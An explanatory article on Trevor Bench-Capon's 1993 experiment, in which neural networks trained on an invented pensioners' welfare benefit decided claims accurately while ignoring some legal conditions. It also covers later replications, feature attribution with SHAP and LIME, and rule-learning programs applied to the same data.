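# Trevor Bench-Capon's "Neural Networks and Open Texture" (1993) and whether networks learn the law behind decisions

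## Open texture and the invented welfare benefit

In the six-page paper *Neural Networks and Open Texture* (1993), Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, asked whether a neural network that learns from past legal decisions also learns the law behind them. A neural network is a program that adjusts itself to examples instead of following written rules. Bench-Capon made up a welfare benefit with six conditions, generated thousands of claims, and trained small networks to identify which ones qualify. The networks decided about 99% of new claims correctly while ignoring two of the six conditions. In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (2021), Steging, Renooij and Verheij repeated the experiment with current software and used it to build a method for testing whether a model has learned the right reasons.

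### From porous concepts to chicken coops

The phrase "open texture" comes from the philosophy of language. In 1945 Friedrich Waismann argued against the doctrine that the meaning of a statement is the method of verifying it, pointing to a property of everyday concepts that he called *Porosität der Begriffe*, the porosity of concepts. William Kneale, who spoke at the same symposium, supplied the English term, according to Thornton's *Closing In on Open Texture* (2023).

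Shapiro and Roberts (2019), drawing on Waismann in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, define a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the word nor the facts settle whether the word applies. One of Waismann's examples is a substance that looks like gold and passes every chemical test for gold, but gives off a new kind of radiation. The definition of gold doesn't settle whether this substance is gold, because nobody had such a substance in mind when framing it. Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. We can make "heap" precise by fixing a number of grains, but fixes of that sort don't remove open texture, because nobody knows beforehand where the next gap will appear.

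The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart brought the term "open texture" into law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In the chapter "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism", he discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a motor-car, but an electric toy motor-car is a harder case. Hart traced the difficulty to two human handicaps. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so their aims are partly unformed. They preferred quiet to cars, but they never weighed quiet against children's toys. Whoever decides an unforeseen case must therefore make a fresh choice. Hart did not think more detailed drafting was the solution, even as an ideal, because a rule that fixed everything in advance would settle "in the dark" questions that people can judge sensibly only once they arise.

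Courts do meet such cases. One is *Garner v Burr*, a 1951 English case discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* (2002). A statute made it an offence to use a "vehicle" without pneumatic tyres on a road. Lawrence Burr had put his chicken coop on iron wheels and towed it along a road with a tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they thought a chicken coop was not a vehicle. The appeal court reversed the decision, though both courts knew what the English word means. The Lord Chief Justice reasoned that one purpose of the rules was to protect road surfaces, and that the Act was aimed at anything on wheels behind a tractor or motor vehicle.

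Scholars dispute whether Hart and Waismann meant the same thing by "open texture". Thornton argues that they did not, because Waismann was concerned with concepts that look precise until a freak case turns up, while Hart was concerned with something closer to the ordinary vagueness of legal rules. Researchers in artificial intelligence and law follow the broader legal usage. Bench-Capon and Visser, in *Open Texture and Ontologies in Legal Information Systems*, call a concept open-textured if the law does not state its conditions tightly and leaves the courts to resolve them case by case. In this sense, a legal concept is open-textured when nobody has settled in advance how it applies to unforeseen or borderline cases.

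### Why networks looked attractive

Legal computing in the 1980s relied heavily on expert systems. As Bench-Capon described it in a later paper, knowledge engineers drew out what specialists knew and wrote it in a form a computer could execute. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986), a well-known example from Imperial College London, translated a large part of a citizenship statute into if-then rules. One rule, roughly, makes a person a British citizen if they were born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force and had a parent who was then a citizen or settled there. The program replaces each defined concept with the more basic ones in its definition until it reaches concepts the Act does not define. For those, it needs an answer from the user or some other source.

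A date of birth is easy to supply, but the Act also contains vague phrases such as "being a good character" and "having reasonable excuse". Sergot and colleagues chose the simplest treatment, which was to assume that the vague concept applies and qualify the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". This is accurate, but it leaves the user with the difficult part, which is deciding whether the concept applies.

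Expert systems worked by deduction, but Hart had held that deduction cannot settle how a rule applies in the "penumbra" of debatable cases around its settled core. Bench-Capon and Visser report that some took this to undercut the whole idea of such systems in law. Builders commonly restricted their systems to easy cases, but that requires some way of telling easy cases from hard ones, and much of what is distinctive in legal reasoning happens in the hard ones. Other researchers wrote competing rules for and against applying a concept, or matched new cases with old ones. Bench-Capon complained in 1993 that none of these techniques had fully succeeded and that all needed an expert to analyse the concept and a great deal of skilled labour.

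Atkinson, Prakken and Wyner (2013) write in *Overview of Trevor Bench-Capon's Research* that Bench-Capon trained as a philosopher at Oxford and then spent six years in the civil service, the last of them at the Department of Health and Social Security, on a project about knowledge-based systems for organisations that administer legislation. He then joined the Imperial group and worked on turning legislation into logic programs.

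Neural networks seemed to offer a way to do without the expert. Verheij recalls in a commentary on the 1993 paper that they had recently helped with problems, such as reading handwritten characters, that had looked unsolvable for logic-based programs. They were attractive for law because a network needs only a stock of decided cases. In the purest form of the idea, nobody has to understand the concept, because the developer enters every available fact about each case and training determines which facts matter.

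Open texture is still a problem for legal AI. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) says that terms such as "reasonable" and "unconscionable" are especially hard for language models because nobody can break them down into well-defined factors. *Closing the Loop* (2026), on legal AI that works with formally verified law, accepts that some legal arguments may be neither provable nor disprovable, but suggests that a computer could at least check whether an argument addresses every required factor.

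### Outcomes and reasons

The networks in the 1993 paper were feed-forward, meaning that numbers pass in one direction through layers of units called nodes. The input layer takes one number for each fact about the case, such as an age, or 1 for yes and 0 for no. It is followed by one or more hidden layers, so called because their values are neither the input nor the answer. The output layer gives the result as a single number, 1 for entitlement and 0 for refusal.

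Links run from every node to every node in the next layer, and each link has a weight. A node multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its link, adds up the products, adds a constant of its own (the bias), and squeezes the total into a fixed range. In symbols, a node with inputs x₁ to xₙ typically computes

output = σ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the w's are the weights, b is the bias and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

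Training means finding good weights and biases. The developer supplies cases labelled with their correct outcomes. The training procedure, back-propagation, runs a case through the network, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the weights and biases slightly to reduce the error. The network has converged when its outputs are close enough to the labels for a set number of training cases. The developer then tests it on new cases, because a network could do well on its training cases merely by memorising them. Accuracy is the share of these test cases that the network classifies correctly.

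Accuracy measures only whether outcomes are correct. A decision also has a rationale, which Steging and colleagues define as the knowledge structure that can justify it, such as the rule behind it. A rationale is sound if it matches the law that governs the case. A correct outcome can rest on an unsound rationale. For example, a clerk who checks where claimants live but not their ages would correctly refuse a pensioners' benefit to someone who is too young and lives abroad, but would wrongly pay it to an equally young claimant who lives in Britain.

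Bench-Capon observed that in speech or image recognition, a correct answer is justification enough. In law, a decision also needs an explanation, and the main criticism of neural networks was that they gave none. Their defenders replied that one could recover the rationale by examining the weights, or extract symbolic rules from them. This was ambitious, because even Bench-Capon's smallest network, with 64 inputs and 12 hidden nodes, had 793 weights and biases, and none of these had a legal meaning of its own.

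Bench-Capon tested whether a network can classify cases in an open-textured field using only past cases, whether examining the trained network yields an acceptable rationale for its classifications, and whether the network can help someone who does not know the rules to find them.

Real decisions would have been poor material for this, because if a field of law is not well understood, nobody can check whether the network's rationale is right. With an invented law, the experimenter knows the correct rationale from the start and can generate as many cases as he likes with whatever properties he needs. Bench-Capon acknowledged the drawback that a benefit with six sharp conditions is not open-textured, and only appears so to someone who does not know the conditions.

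### The six conditions

The benefit helps pensioners with the expense of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. A claimant qualifies only if all six conditions hold:

Eligible ⇔ C1 ∧ C2 ∧ C3 ∧ C4 ∧ C5 ∧ C6

The sign ⇔ stands for "if and only if" and ∧ for "and".

| Condition | Formula | Kind of function |
|---|---|---|
| C1: the claimant is of pensionable age | (woman and age ≥ 60) or (man and age ≥ 65) | threshold that depends on sex |
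| C2: the claimant paid contributions in four of the last five relevant years | number of paid years ≥ 4 | four out of five, in any order |
| C3: the claimant is the patient's spouse | spouse = yes | positive Boolean (a "yes" is needed) |
| C4: the claimant is not absent from the UK | absent = no | negative Boolean (a "no" is needed) |
| C5: the claimant's capital is not more than £3,000 | capital ≤ 3,000 | simple threshold |
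| C6: the hospital is near for an in-patient, far for an out-patient | (in-patient and distance < 50) or (out-patient and distance ≥ 50) | XOR-like |

The original wording of C6 refers only to "a certain distance"; the figure is 50 miles. A claimant with exactly £3,000 meets C5 under Bench-Capon's wording but not under the formula that Steging and colleagues use.

The mixture is deliberate. *Arguments, rules and cases in law*, a later description of the data, ranks the conditions by how hard they should be for a network to learn, from easiest to hardest, as C3, C4, C5, C2, C1 and C6. In C1, a claimant's sex matters only between the ages of 60 and 65. C6 is an "exclusive or" (XOR) condition, which holds when exactly one of two statements is true. The statements are "the patient is an out-patient" and "the hospital is less than 50 miles away". A distance of 30 miles therefore counts for an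 in-patient and against an out-patient, and on its own gives no information about who qualifies.

A woman of 62 is over 60, so she meets C1. She paid contributions in every one of the last five years except the third, and four paid years are enough for C2. The patient is her husband (C3), she lives in Britain rather than abroad (C4), and her savings of £2,400 are below the limit (C5). He is an in-patient at a hospital 30 miles away, which satisfies C6, so she gets the benefit. A man of 62 in the same position would fail C1 and get nothing. The woman would fail C6 if her husband became an out-patient at the same hospital, but she would qualify again if that hospital were 70 miles away.

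### Two ways to refuse a claim

Twelve facts decide a claim: age, sex, the five contribution years, marriage to the patient, absence, capital, type of patient and distance. Bench-Capon added 52 noise features, inputs with no bearing on the outcome, for a total of 64. He wanted to see whether irrelevant facts did any harm, since a developer who knows nothing about the law and includes every available fact will include many of them. In Steging and colleagues' version, each noise feature is a whole number from 0 to 100.

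A computer program generated 2,400 claims for each training set, half granted and half refused. For each granted claim, the program picked values at random from the ranges that satisfy the six conditions. It divided the 1,200 refused claims into six groups of 200 and made each group fail a different condition. How it set the values for the other five conditions depended on the kind of data.

In fail-many data, which Steging and colleagues call type A, the program filled in the remaining facts at random across their full ranges. Most refused claims fail several conditions by chance, because random values seldom satisfy the law. Only six of the 32 possible patterns of five yes-or-no contribution years contain four or more paid years, so a random claimant fails C2 about 81% of the time. With capital spread evenly between nothing and £10,000, about 70% of random claimants are over the limit.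 On average, a refused claim in the 1993 data failed 4.1 of the six conditions.

In fail-one data, or type B, the program made sure that every refused claim failed one condition and satisfied the other five. The man of 62 belongs here because he fails only the age condition. A model that overlooks the age condition but applies the other five correctly would grant all 200 claims that fail on age alone.

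## Right outcomes with two conditions ignored

Bench-Capon began with fail-many data. He trained three networks on 2,400 claims. The first had one hidden layer (12 nodes), the second had two (24 and 6) and the third had three (24, 10 and 3). He found that other shapes made little difference. All three converged, and he tested them on 2,000 new claims from the same program. The network with one hidden layer decided 99.25% of them correctly, the one with two layers 98.90%, and the one with three 98.75%. Bench-Capon called this very encouraging and thought it might be acceptable even in a legal application.

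### Varying one condition at a time

To test how the networks handled age, he then made up claims that satisfied the other five conditions and varied the claimant's age from 0 to 100 in steps of five, once for men and once for women. Only age and sex can decide these claims, so a network that has learned C1 should give an output near 0 for women under 60 and men under 65, and near 1 for everyone else. Steging and colleagues later called this kind of collection a dedicated test set, because a model can do well on it only by learning the one condition that varies.

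The networks with one and two hidden layers gave an output close to 1 at every age, for both sexes. A ten-year-old who met the other conditions would have received the pensioners' benefit. The network with three hidden layers did respond to age and sex, but it started granting claims at far too low an age and set the ages for men and women 15 years apart instead of five. It was also the least accurate of the three, so a developer who chose the most accurate network would have discarded the only one that took age into account.

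The networks did even worse on the distance condition. When Bench-Capon varied the distance for in-patients and out-patients, all three networks gave an output close to 1 throughout. The woman of 62 would have wrongly kept her benefit when her husband became an out-patient. Bench-Capon got broadly the same results in similar experiments with blurred conditions, so sharp thresholds were not the cause.

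### Why the mistakes did not show

A network can ignore two of the six conditions and still be right 99% of the time, because a fail-many claim that fails one condition usually fails others too. Bench-Capon calculated this effect for a network that tests only the spouse condition and treats the other five as satisfied. It correctly refuses all 200 claims that the program built to fail that condition. It also refuses about half of the other 1,000 claims that should be refused, because their value for "spouse" is random, which brings the total to about 700.

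Each further condition catches its own 200 claims and half of whatever is left. With k known conditions, the network misses

200 × (6 − k) / 2ᵏ

refused claims, and it decides all 1,200 good claims correctly.

| Conditions known | Refused claims caught, out of 1,200 | Share of refused claims | Accuracy on all 2,400 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 58.3% | 79.2% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 83.3% | 91.7% |
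| 3 | 1,125 | 93.7% | 96.9% |
| 4 | 1,175 | 97.9% | 99.0% |

Four conditions are therefore enough for an accuracy of about 99%, which is very close to what the networks achieved.

Bench-Capon's arithmetic assumes that a random claim fails each condition half the time. That is right for the spouse, absence and distance conditions, but random claims fail the other three more often. On his assumption, a refused claim would fail 3.5 conditions on average, but the average in his data was 4.1, so the masking must have been stronger than he calculated.

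How much stronger is a matter of simple probability, given the feature ranges that Steging and colleagues published in 2021. The following calculation is new and appears in neither paper. Take a rule that applies C2 to C5 perfectly and ignores age and distance. It goes wrong only on a claim that the program built to fail C1 or C6 and that happens to satisfy the other four. The chance of satisfying those four at random is

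6/32 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 3/10 ≈ 0.014

for contributions, spouse, absence and capital. Of the 400 claims built to fail C1 or C6, between five and six slip through, so the rule scores about 99.8% on 2,400 fail-many claims. Even a rule with only three conditions (contributions, spouse and capital) would score 99.3%. An accuracy of 99% is thus weak evidence that a network has learned even four.

In the fail-one data, each bad claim fails only one condition, so a rule that ignores age and distance grants all 400 claims that fail on either of them. If half the claims in the test set are good, that rule's accuracy drops to 83.3%, and the accuracy of the rule with three conditions drops to 75%.

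Bench-Capon tested his networks on a set in which each refused claim failed only one condition. They scored 72.25% with one hidden layer, 76.67% with two and 74.33% with three. The drop in accuracy supports his explanation, as he argued, but the figures are hard to interpret because he does not state in the 1993 paper what share of the test claims qualified for the benefit. If half did, all three networks did worse than a perfect four-condition rule. If none did, that rule would have scored 66.7% and all three networks did better.

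### Retraining on fail-one claims

Bench-Capon next trained the networks again, this time on fail-one data. The network with three hidden layers did not converge and never got much above 80%. The other two did:

| | First test set (fail-many) | Fail-one test set |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, trained on fail-many data | 99.25% | 72.25% |
| One hidden layer, trained on fail-one data | 99.25% | 97.91% |
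| Two hidden layers, trained on fail-many data | 98.90% | 76.67% |
| Two hidden layers, trained on fail-one data | 99.00% | 98.08% |

Changing the training data made almost no difference to the results on the first test set, so those results alone gave no reason to prefer the retrained networks.

The networks now handled age and distance much better, however. Their output rose steeply with age, and the gap between the sexes was the correct five years. The thresholds were still wrong, at about 45 for women and 50 for men, both 15 years too low. The distance limit was almost exact for in-patients. For out-patients, the networks began to grant claims at about 40 miles instead of 50, so at 40 miles they accepted both kinds of patient.

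A network could be 15 years out on age and still score 98% on fail-one claims, because the error affects only claimants in the 15-year gap. If ages are spread evenly, as in the 2021 data, about a quarter of the 200 claims that fail on age fall into that gap. That is some 48 mistakes in a balanced set of 2,400, or 2%, which is about as many as the networks made altogether. Fail-one tests are much more demanding than fail-many tests, but a network can still score well on them with a badly placed threshold.

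Bench-Capon did not regard the retraining as a solution. Each kind of network did well on claims like those it had been trained on, so its accuracy on them did not show whether its rationale was sound. He needed to know the conditions, which he had written himself, to see that the first networks ignored age and distance. Someone without that knowledge could have mistaken the four conditions those networks did use for the whole law. Retraining requires the same knowledge, because nobody can generate claims that fail only one condition without knowing all the conditions, and networks were supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

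### The 2021 repetition

Bench-Capon reported one score for each network and test, and he left out details such as the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment. Steging and colleagues rebuilt the three networks in scikit-learn, a software package, with the same numbers of nodes and an S-shaped activation function typical of the early 1990s. They generated new data, trained and tested the networks 50 times, and reported the averages. To check whether a shortage of examples explained the 1993 result, they also ran everything with 50,000 training claims instead of 2,400.

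They also turned Bench-Capon's graphs into scores. Their age test and distance test each hold 40,000 claims that satisfy five conditions. Age or distance varies in steps of five, and each combination occurs 1,000 times. Good claims make up 42.5% of the age test and 50% of the distance test.

The table gives the lowest and highest averages among the three networks. The last three rows are simple benchmarks calculated from the make-up of the test sets.

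| Training data or rule | Fail-many test | Fail-one test | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 fail-many claims | 98.9–99.0% | 71.0–72.6% | 50.5–53.2% | 50.0–50.1% |
| 2,400 fail-one claims | 94.0–96.1% | 86.3–90.5% | 83.8–86.4% | 74.6–85.8% |
| 50,000 fail-many claims | 99.8% | 81.0–83.5% | 60.2–65.0% | 64.2–66.5% |
| 50,000 fail-one claims | 99.0–99.6% | 97.5–98.5% | 96.7–98.5% | 95.7–97.2% |
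| Grant every claim | 50% | 50% | 42.5% | 50% |
| Refuse every claim | 50% | 50% | 57.5% | 50% |
| Apply C2 to C5 perfectly, ignore age and distance | 99.8% | 83.3% | 42.5% | 50% |

The first row reproduces the 1993 finding. The networks are right on 99% of ordinary test claims, but on the distance test they do no better than a program that grants everything. On the age test they do worse than a program that refuses everything but better than one that grants everything, so age had some influence. This makes sense because every good claim comes from someone aged 60 or over, so a high age indicates entitlement even if the network has not found the threshold. Distance and patient type indicate entitlement only when the network combines them.

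Here the balance of the fail-one test is known, and the networks score well below the 83.3% they would get by learning four conditions perfectly. A network that grants every good claim but scores only 72% also grants more than half of the claims it should refuse.

The 2021 repetition did not fully match the 1993 results. With 2,400 fail-one claims, Bench-Capon's networks had reached 98% on the fail-one test with no loss of accuracy on the first test set. The 2021 networks reached at most 90.5%, and their accuracy on fail-many claims fell by three to five points. The difference is hard to explain without the missing details from 1993. The three-layer network, which had failed to converge for Bench-Capon, was erratic in 2021 too. Its distance score had a standard deviation of almost 13 points across the 50 runs, which a single run per network could not have shown.

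The two experiments' results on age are more similar than they appear. Thresholds like those in 1993, 45 for women and 50 for men, would give the wrong answer for six of the 40 combinations of age and sex in the 2021 test, for a score of 85%. The networks trained on 2,400 fail-one claims scored between 83.8% and 86.4%. They placed the distance threshold correctly at 50 miles, which Bench-Capon's network had done only for in-patients.

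With 50,000 fail-one claims, the graph showed the average output rising at the right ages, 60 for women and 65 for men. The score could not have established this. The ages go up in steps of five years, so sex affects the outcome only for men of exactly 60, who make up 2.5% of the age test. A network that used 60 as the threshold for everyone would score 97.5%.

### The other four conditions

In Bench-Capon's explanation, the networks learned four conditions and ignored two. Rijsbosch (2021), in *Responsible AI*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Groningen, checked this with a separate test set for each of the six conditions. He used the same three network designs and averaged the results over 100 runs. The network with one hidden layer scored as follows.

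| Condition tested | Trained on 2,400 fail-many claims | Trained on 2,400 fail-one claims |
|---|---|---|
| C1: age | 59.2% | 85.7% |
| C2: contributions | 76.9% | 92.8% |
| C3: spouse | 84.5% | 96.1% |
| C4: absence | 85.2% | 96.1% |
| C5: capital | 78.8% | 88.3% |
| C6: distance | 50.5% | 86.1% |

After training on fail-many data, the network had not properly learned any of the six conditions, not even the two that depend on a single yes or no, which explains why the fail-one scores fall below 83.3%. Yet it decided 98.6% of fail-many claims correctly. Rijsbosch suggests that the networks may have picked up some other pattern in the data. One candidate is a points system. If refused claims typically fail four conditions, a network can add up the signs for and against a claim and refuse it when enough of them are against. Such a network would reject nearly every invalid fail-many claim but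 would often accept a claim that fails only one condition. This would fit the scores, but nobody has shown that the networks work this way.

A lawyer would find a points system stranger than an ignored condition, because under this law someone who is not married to the patient cannot qualify, however old or poor they are and however many contributions they have paid.

### More claims or different claims

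A developer who found such faults would probably first try more data, a bigger network or cleaner inputs. More data does help: when Steging and colleagues increased the training set from 2,400 to 50,000 fail-many claims, the distance score rose from 50% to about 65% and the age score from just over 50% to between 60% and 65%. But training on 2,400 fail-one claims produced higher scores on both tests than training on 50,000 fail-many claims.

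The reason becomes clear from counting the claims that can teach a network about age or distance. A claim that fails on age and on three other points gives a network little reason to attend to age, because the other points already account for the refusal. The useful claims are those that fail on age alone. By the same calculation as before, the numbers to expect are:

| Training data | Claims that fail on age alone | Claims that fail on distance alone |
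|---|---|---|
| 2,400 fail-many claims | 1 or 2 | about 1 |
| 50,000 fail-many claims | about 29 | about 22 |
| 2,400 fail-one claims | 200 | 200 |
| 50,000 fail-one claims | about 4,170 | about 4,170 |

The scores on the age and distance tests rise in the same order. A developer would have to collect about 340,000 fail-many claims to get 200 that fail on age alone.

Accuracy on fail-many claims does not show any of this, and can even be misleading. Among the networks trained on 2,400 claims, those that had learned age and distance less well scored 99%, while the better ones scored 94% to 96%. With 50,000 training claims, the networks trained on fail-many data still score higher, but only slightly.

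Larger networks helped little. When Rijsbosch added nodes to the hidden layers of networks trained on fail-many claims, their accuracy on fail-one claims rose from about 74% to at most about 80%. Networks with more layers did not converge on the same data. Removing all 52 noise features raised accuracy on fail-one claims to about 85%. Irrelevant features do seem to make the conditions harder to learn, although Bench-Capon's conclusion that they did little harm is nearly true of accuracy on fail-many claims.

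The age and distance conditions might still have been too difficult for networks of this size. Steging and colleagues tested this with a simplified benefit that has only those two conditions and no noise features. Networks trained on 50,000 claims did well with either kind of data. After fail-many training, they scored at least 99.6% on the age test and between 97.7% and 98.2% on the distance test. Fail-one training raised the distance scores to between 98.0% and 99.1% and left the age scores about the same.

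So the networks could learn both conditions, including the XOR-like one. In the simplified benefit a refused claim can fail at most two conditions, and even in fail-many data, thousands of the 25,000 refused claims fail on age alone or distance alone. The simplified version also dropped the noise, but that alone doesn't explain the improvement. When Rijsbosch removed the noise and kept all six conditions, the networks trained on fail-many data still got about 15% of fail-one claims wrong.

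## Looking for the rule inside the model

A dedicated test set exposes a fault only if someone already knows which condition to test. Defenders of neural networks had promised that people could instead examine the trained network and read off its rationale. Bench-Capon tried this in 1993. Later researchers tried again with better tools, and with programs that produce rules people can read.

### Running the network backwards

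Bench-Capon saw nothing in the raw weights to suggest that a claimant's sex mattered more than some of the noise features. He therefore inverted the network, making the outcome its input and the 64 features its outputs, and trained it on the data. Given a 1 for entitlement, the inverted network produces a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. A feature with no bearing on entitlement should come out near 0.5, so he judged a feature's relevance by how far its number was from 0.5.

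| Feature | Output of the inverted network | Average among qualifying claims |
|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 0.995 | 1 |
| Absent | 0.016 | 0 |
| Five contribution years | 0.797 to 0.920 | 0.83 |
| Capital | 0.118 | 0.15 |
| Age | 0.779 | 0.81 |
| Noise feature 8 | 0.776 | 0.5 |
| Noise feature 16 | 0.720 | 0.5 |
| Sex (male = 1) | 0.354 | about 0.5 |
| Patient type | 0.409 | 0.5 |
| Distance | 0.56 | 0.5 |

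Bench-Capon found this fairly encouraging. Ten of the twelve relevant features were among the twelve outputs furthest from 0.5. The other two outputs were noise features, both ranked above sex. The two relevant features missing from the twelve were distance and patient type.

The right-hand column is a new calculation that uses the feature ranges published in 2021, with each feature rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It suggests that the inverted network was approximating the average value of each feature among claims with a given outcome, which is about the best a network can do when the outcome is its only input. Most of the outputs are close to those averages, except those for the two noise features. Bench-Capon suspected a spurious correlation, but if the noise values were spread evenly, their average over 1,200 granted claims would be very unlikely to reach 0.776 by chance.

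If this reading is right, the inverted network describes the claims, not the network that classifies them. For example, age came out as clearly relevant in the inverted network, but Bench-Capon's networks with one and two hidden layers had ignored it.

Distance and patient type come out near 0.5 for a different reason, which is that they count only in combination. For the XOR-like hospital condition (C6), the combinations are:

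| Out-patient? | Hospital less than 50 miles away? | Condition holds? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | no |

In the two rows where the condition holds, each input is 1 once and 0 once, so each averages 0.5. Each also averages 0.5 in the two rows where the condition fails. Even a network that had fully learned the condition would therefore give 0.5 for both features.

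Finding the relevant features is also not enough, because a rule must state how they matter. Bench-Capon could look for the capital threshold by varying the input, but he could not tell which features to combine, or how. Another published technique for extracting rules also failed to make the connections. He concluded that a network might help someone test a hypothesis about the law, but would not necessarily help them form one.

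### Scores for each feature

Two modern methods, SHAP and LIME, do examine the network that makes the decisions. Both are feature attribution methods, which score how much each input contributed to an output. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one case, runs them through the model, and fits a linear formula to the results. The formula approximates the model only near that case, and its coefficients are the scores. The paper that introduced LIME describes an image classifier that mistook a husky for a wolf because there was snow in the background.

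SHAP scores each feature using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It starts from the model's average output and measures how the expected output changes as each feature becomes known, averaged over the possible orders of revealing them. The scores for a case add up, at least approximately, to the difference between the model's output for that case and its average output.

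This avoids the difficulty with pairs. For example, a model that applies only the hospital condition has an average output of 0.5 if all four combinations in the table are equally common. Learning that the patient is an in-patient leaves the expected output at 0.5, and then learning that the hospital is near raises it to 1. In the opposite order, learning the patient type raises it from 0.5 to 1. Averaged over the two orders, each feature scores 0.25.

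If a model applied the condition backwards and accepted in-patients only at distant hospitals, each feature would get a score of −0.25 for the same case. The sign differs, but ranking the features by the average size of their scores would give the same order for both models.

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, applied SHAP and LIME to their networks for the welfare benefit. They averaged the SHAP scores over 500 test claims from fail-many data. LIME has no built-in way to combine explanations, so they inspected ten individual explanations for each combination of network and training data, 120 in all. These did not contradict the SHAP results.

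SHAP gave a useful but incomplete warning about the networks trained on 2,400 fail-many claims. Most of the relevant features stood out from the 52 noise features, but sex and patient type were missing from the top 20 and distance scored no higher than noise. Someone who knew the law could see from this that the network was neglecting the hospital condition. Steging and colleagues report no such sign for age, although the same network got barely half of the age test right.

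With 50,000 fail-many claims, the ranking no longer showed a problem. Distance and patient type now had high scores, and only sex had a low one, which is reasonable because sex matters only between the ages of 60 and 65. A network that had learned the law could have produced the same ranking. But this network had learned only that distance and patient type matter, not how they affect the decision, and it still got more than a third of the distance test wrong.

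The rankings are also a poor guide to which of two networks is better. The network trained on 2,400 fail-one claims was more accurate on distance, at 86% against 64%, but SHAP again gave sex a low score, and this time gave age one too. A developer who looked only at the scores might well have preferred the worse network.

A single explanation can be just as reassuring. Steging and colleagues give the example of a woman of 84 who meets all six conditions and whose husband is an out-patient 74 miles away. The network trained on 50,000 fail-many claims correctly granted her claim, and the only feature that counted noticeably against her was a missed contribution in the first year. That looks sensible, and a perfect rule would also count it against her, since one missed year makes four paid years less likely until the others are known. Distance and patient type had little effect on the result,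 although under the law the claim would fail if either were different.

Steging and colleagues conclude that a model can be accurate and give weight to the right features while its rationale is still unsound.

### Rules that people can read

A program that writes out its rules in words should avoid the trouble with networks if that trouble is their opacity. In *An Experiment in Discovering Association Rules in the Legal Domain*, Bench-Capon, Coenen and Leng (2000) tried a technique used to analyse supermarket baskets. It searches for attributes that often occur together and reports rules of the form "records with A and B usually have X". A rule's confidence is the share of records matching its first part that also match its second.

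They helped the program considerably by removing all the noise features from 1,200 claims and using their knowledge of the law to turn each number into yes-or-no attributes, such as "under 60". The program found with 100% confidence that claimants under 60 are refused, as are in-patients at distant hospitals. It missed the other half of the hospital condition, that out-patients at nearby hospitals are refused. It could associate only attributes that are present, and the data recorded these claimants as "not distant" and "not an in-patient". For the same reason, it found no rule for refusing someone who is not the patient's spouse.

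The hospital condition also made the rules for granting claims less accurate. One rule for claimants over 65 was right for 43 of 45 people, and the other two were ineligible only because they were visiting in-patients too far away. Bench-Capon and colleagues point out that a person who looked up those exceptions could work out the true condition. They also suggest recording each attribute twice, once for its presence and once for its absence.

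*Induction of Defeasible Logic Theories in the Legal Domain* (Johnston and Governatori, 2003) describes HeRo, a program that learns rules that can override one another. HeRo starts with no rules and repeatedly adds the one that most increases the number of correctly decided cases, also choosing its place in the order of priority, until no further rule helps. It too needed someone to divide the numerical features into suitable ranges.

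HeRo produced a short set of rules that grant the benefit by default but refuse it if the claimant is not the spouse, is absent, is under 60 or has more than £3,000, or if one particular combination of distance and patient type applies. These rules decided 99.8% of claims correctly, and Johnston and Governatori thought a legal worker without technical training would find them easy to understand. They include no condition on contributions. On fail-one data their accuracy fell to 82%, not much better than the 77% of Bench-Capon's best network.

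As printed, the hospital rule excludes in-patients at nearby hospitals, who should qualify. A program that did this would reject about half of all valid claims and could not be 99.8% accurate, so somebody probably swapped a label. A later paper on the same data gives the other half of the condition, also reversed.

Contributions gave the rule learners more trouble than they gave the networks. Možina, Žabkar and colleagues (2006), in *Argument Based Machine Learning Applied to Law*, explain why. A network adds up weighted inputs anyway, so "at least four of these five" comes naturally to it:

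con₁ + con₂ + con₃ + con₄ + con₅ ≥ 4

If-then rules can't express a count, so they need a separate rule for each of the ten possible pairs of missed years. Of 2,400 fail-many claims, only about three to six fail on contributions alone, depending on how the other facts are filled in. Once the other rules are in place, each of these ten rules would correct less than one claim on average, so a program that adds rules only when they improve accuracy is unlikely to add any of them.

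So learners other than neural networks can have this fault too. Fail-many data let any learner skip a condition with little loss of accuracy, and the form of the learner affects which condition it skips. In a more recent example, *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (2023), Paulino-Passos and Toni trained decision trees, which split cases by one yes-or-no question after another, on 2,000 fail-many claims and reached 99.6% accuracy. A related method that reasons from past cases did equally well. The sample explanation for that method includes age, one contribution year, marriage, absence and capital, but not distance, patient type or the other four years. They did not set out to evaluate the rationale thoroughly, and one explanation cannot show what the whole model uses.

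Gaps are easier to spot in readable rules. Anyone who knows the conditions for the benefit can see that HeRo's list leaves out contributions, whereas finding a gap in a network takes a specially designed test.

### Explaining a few cases

Možina and colleagues looked for an easier way to bring in legal knowledge. They started with CN2, a standard program that finds a rule covering many cases with the same outcome, sets those cases aside and repeats. Bench-Capon, a co-author, knew the conditions, but the colleagues who ran the experiment did not. On its own, CN2 produced six rules that were 99% accurate. They included no rule about distance and only one of the ten about contributions, and one rule refused everyone over 89. Accuracy could be that high with this last rule only if the data held few or no qualifying claimants over 89.

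The program then picked the training case that it most often got wrong in repeated trials, and an expert explained the outcome, for example that the hospital was too far away for an in-patient. From then on, at least one rule covering that case had to include the expert's reasons. After six such explanations, the program made no more mistakes in its trials, and it decided 719 of 720 new claims correctly. Its rules included both halves of the hospital condition, with the threshold at 735 instead of the 750 used in this version of the data.

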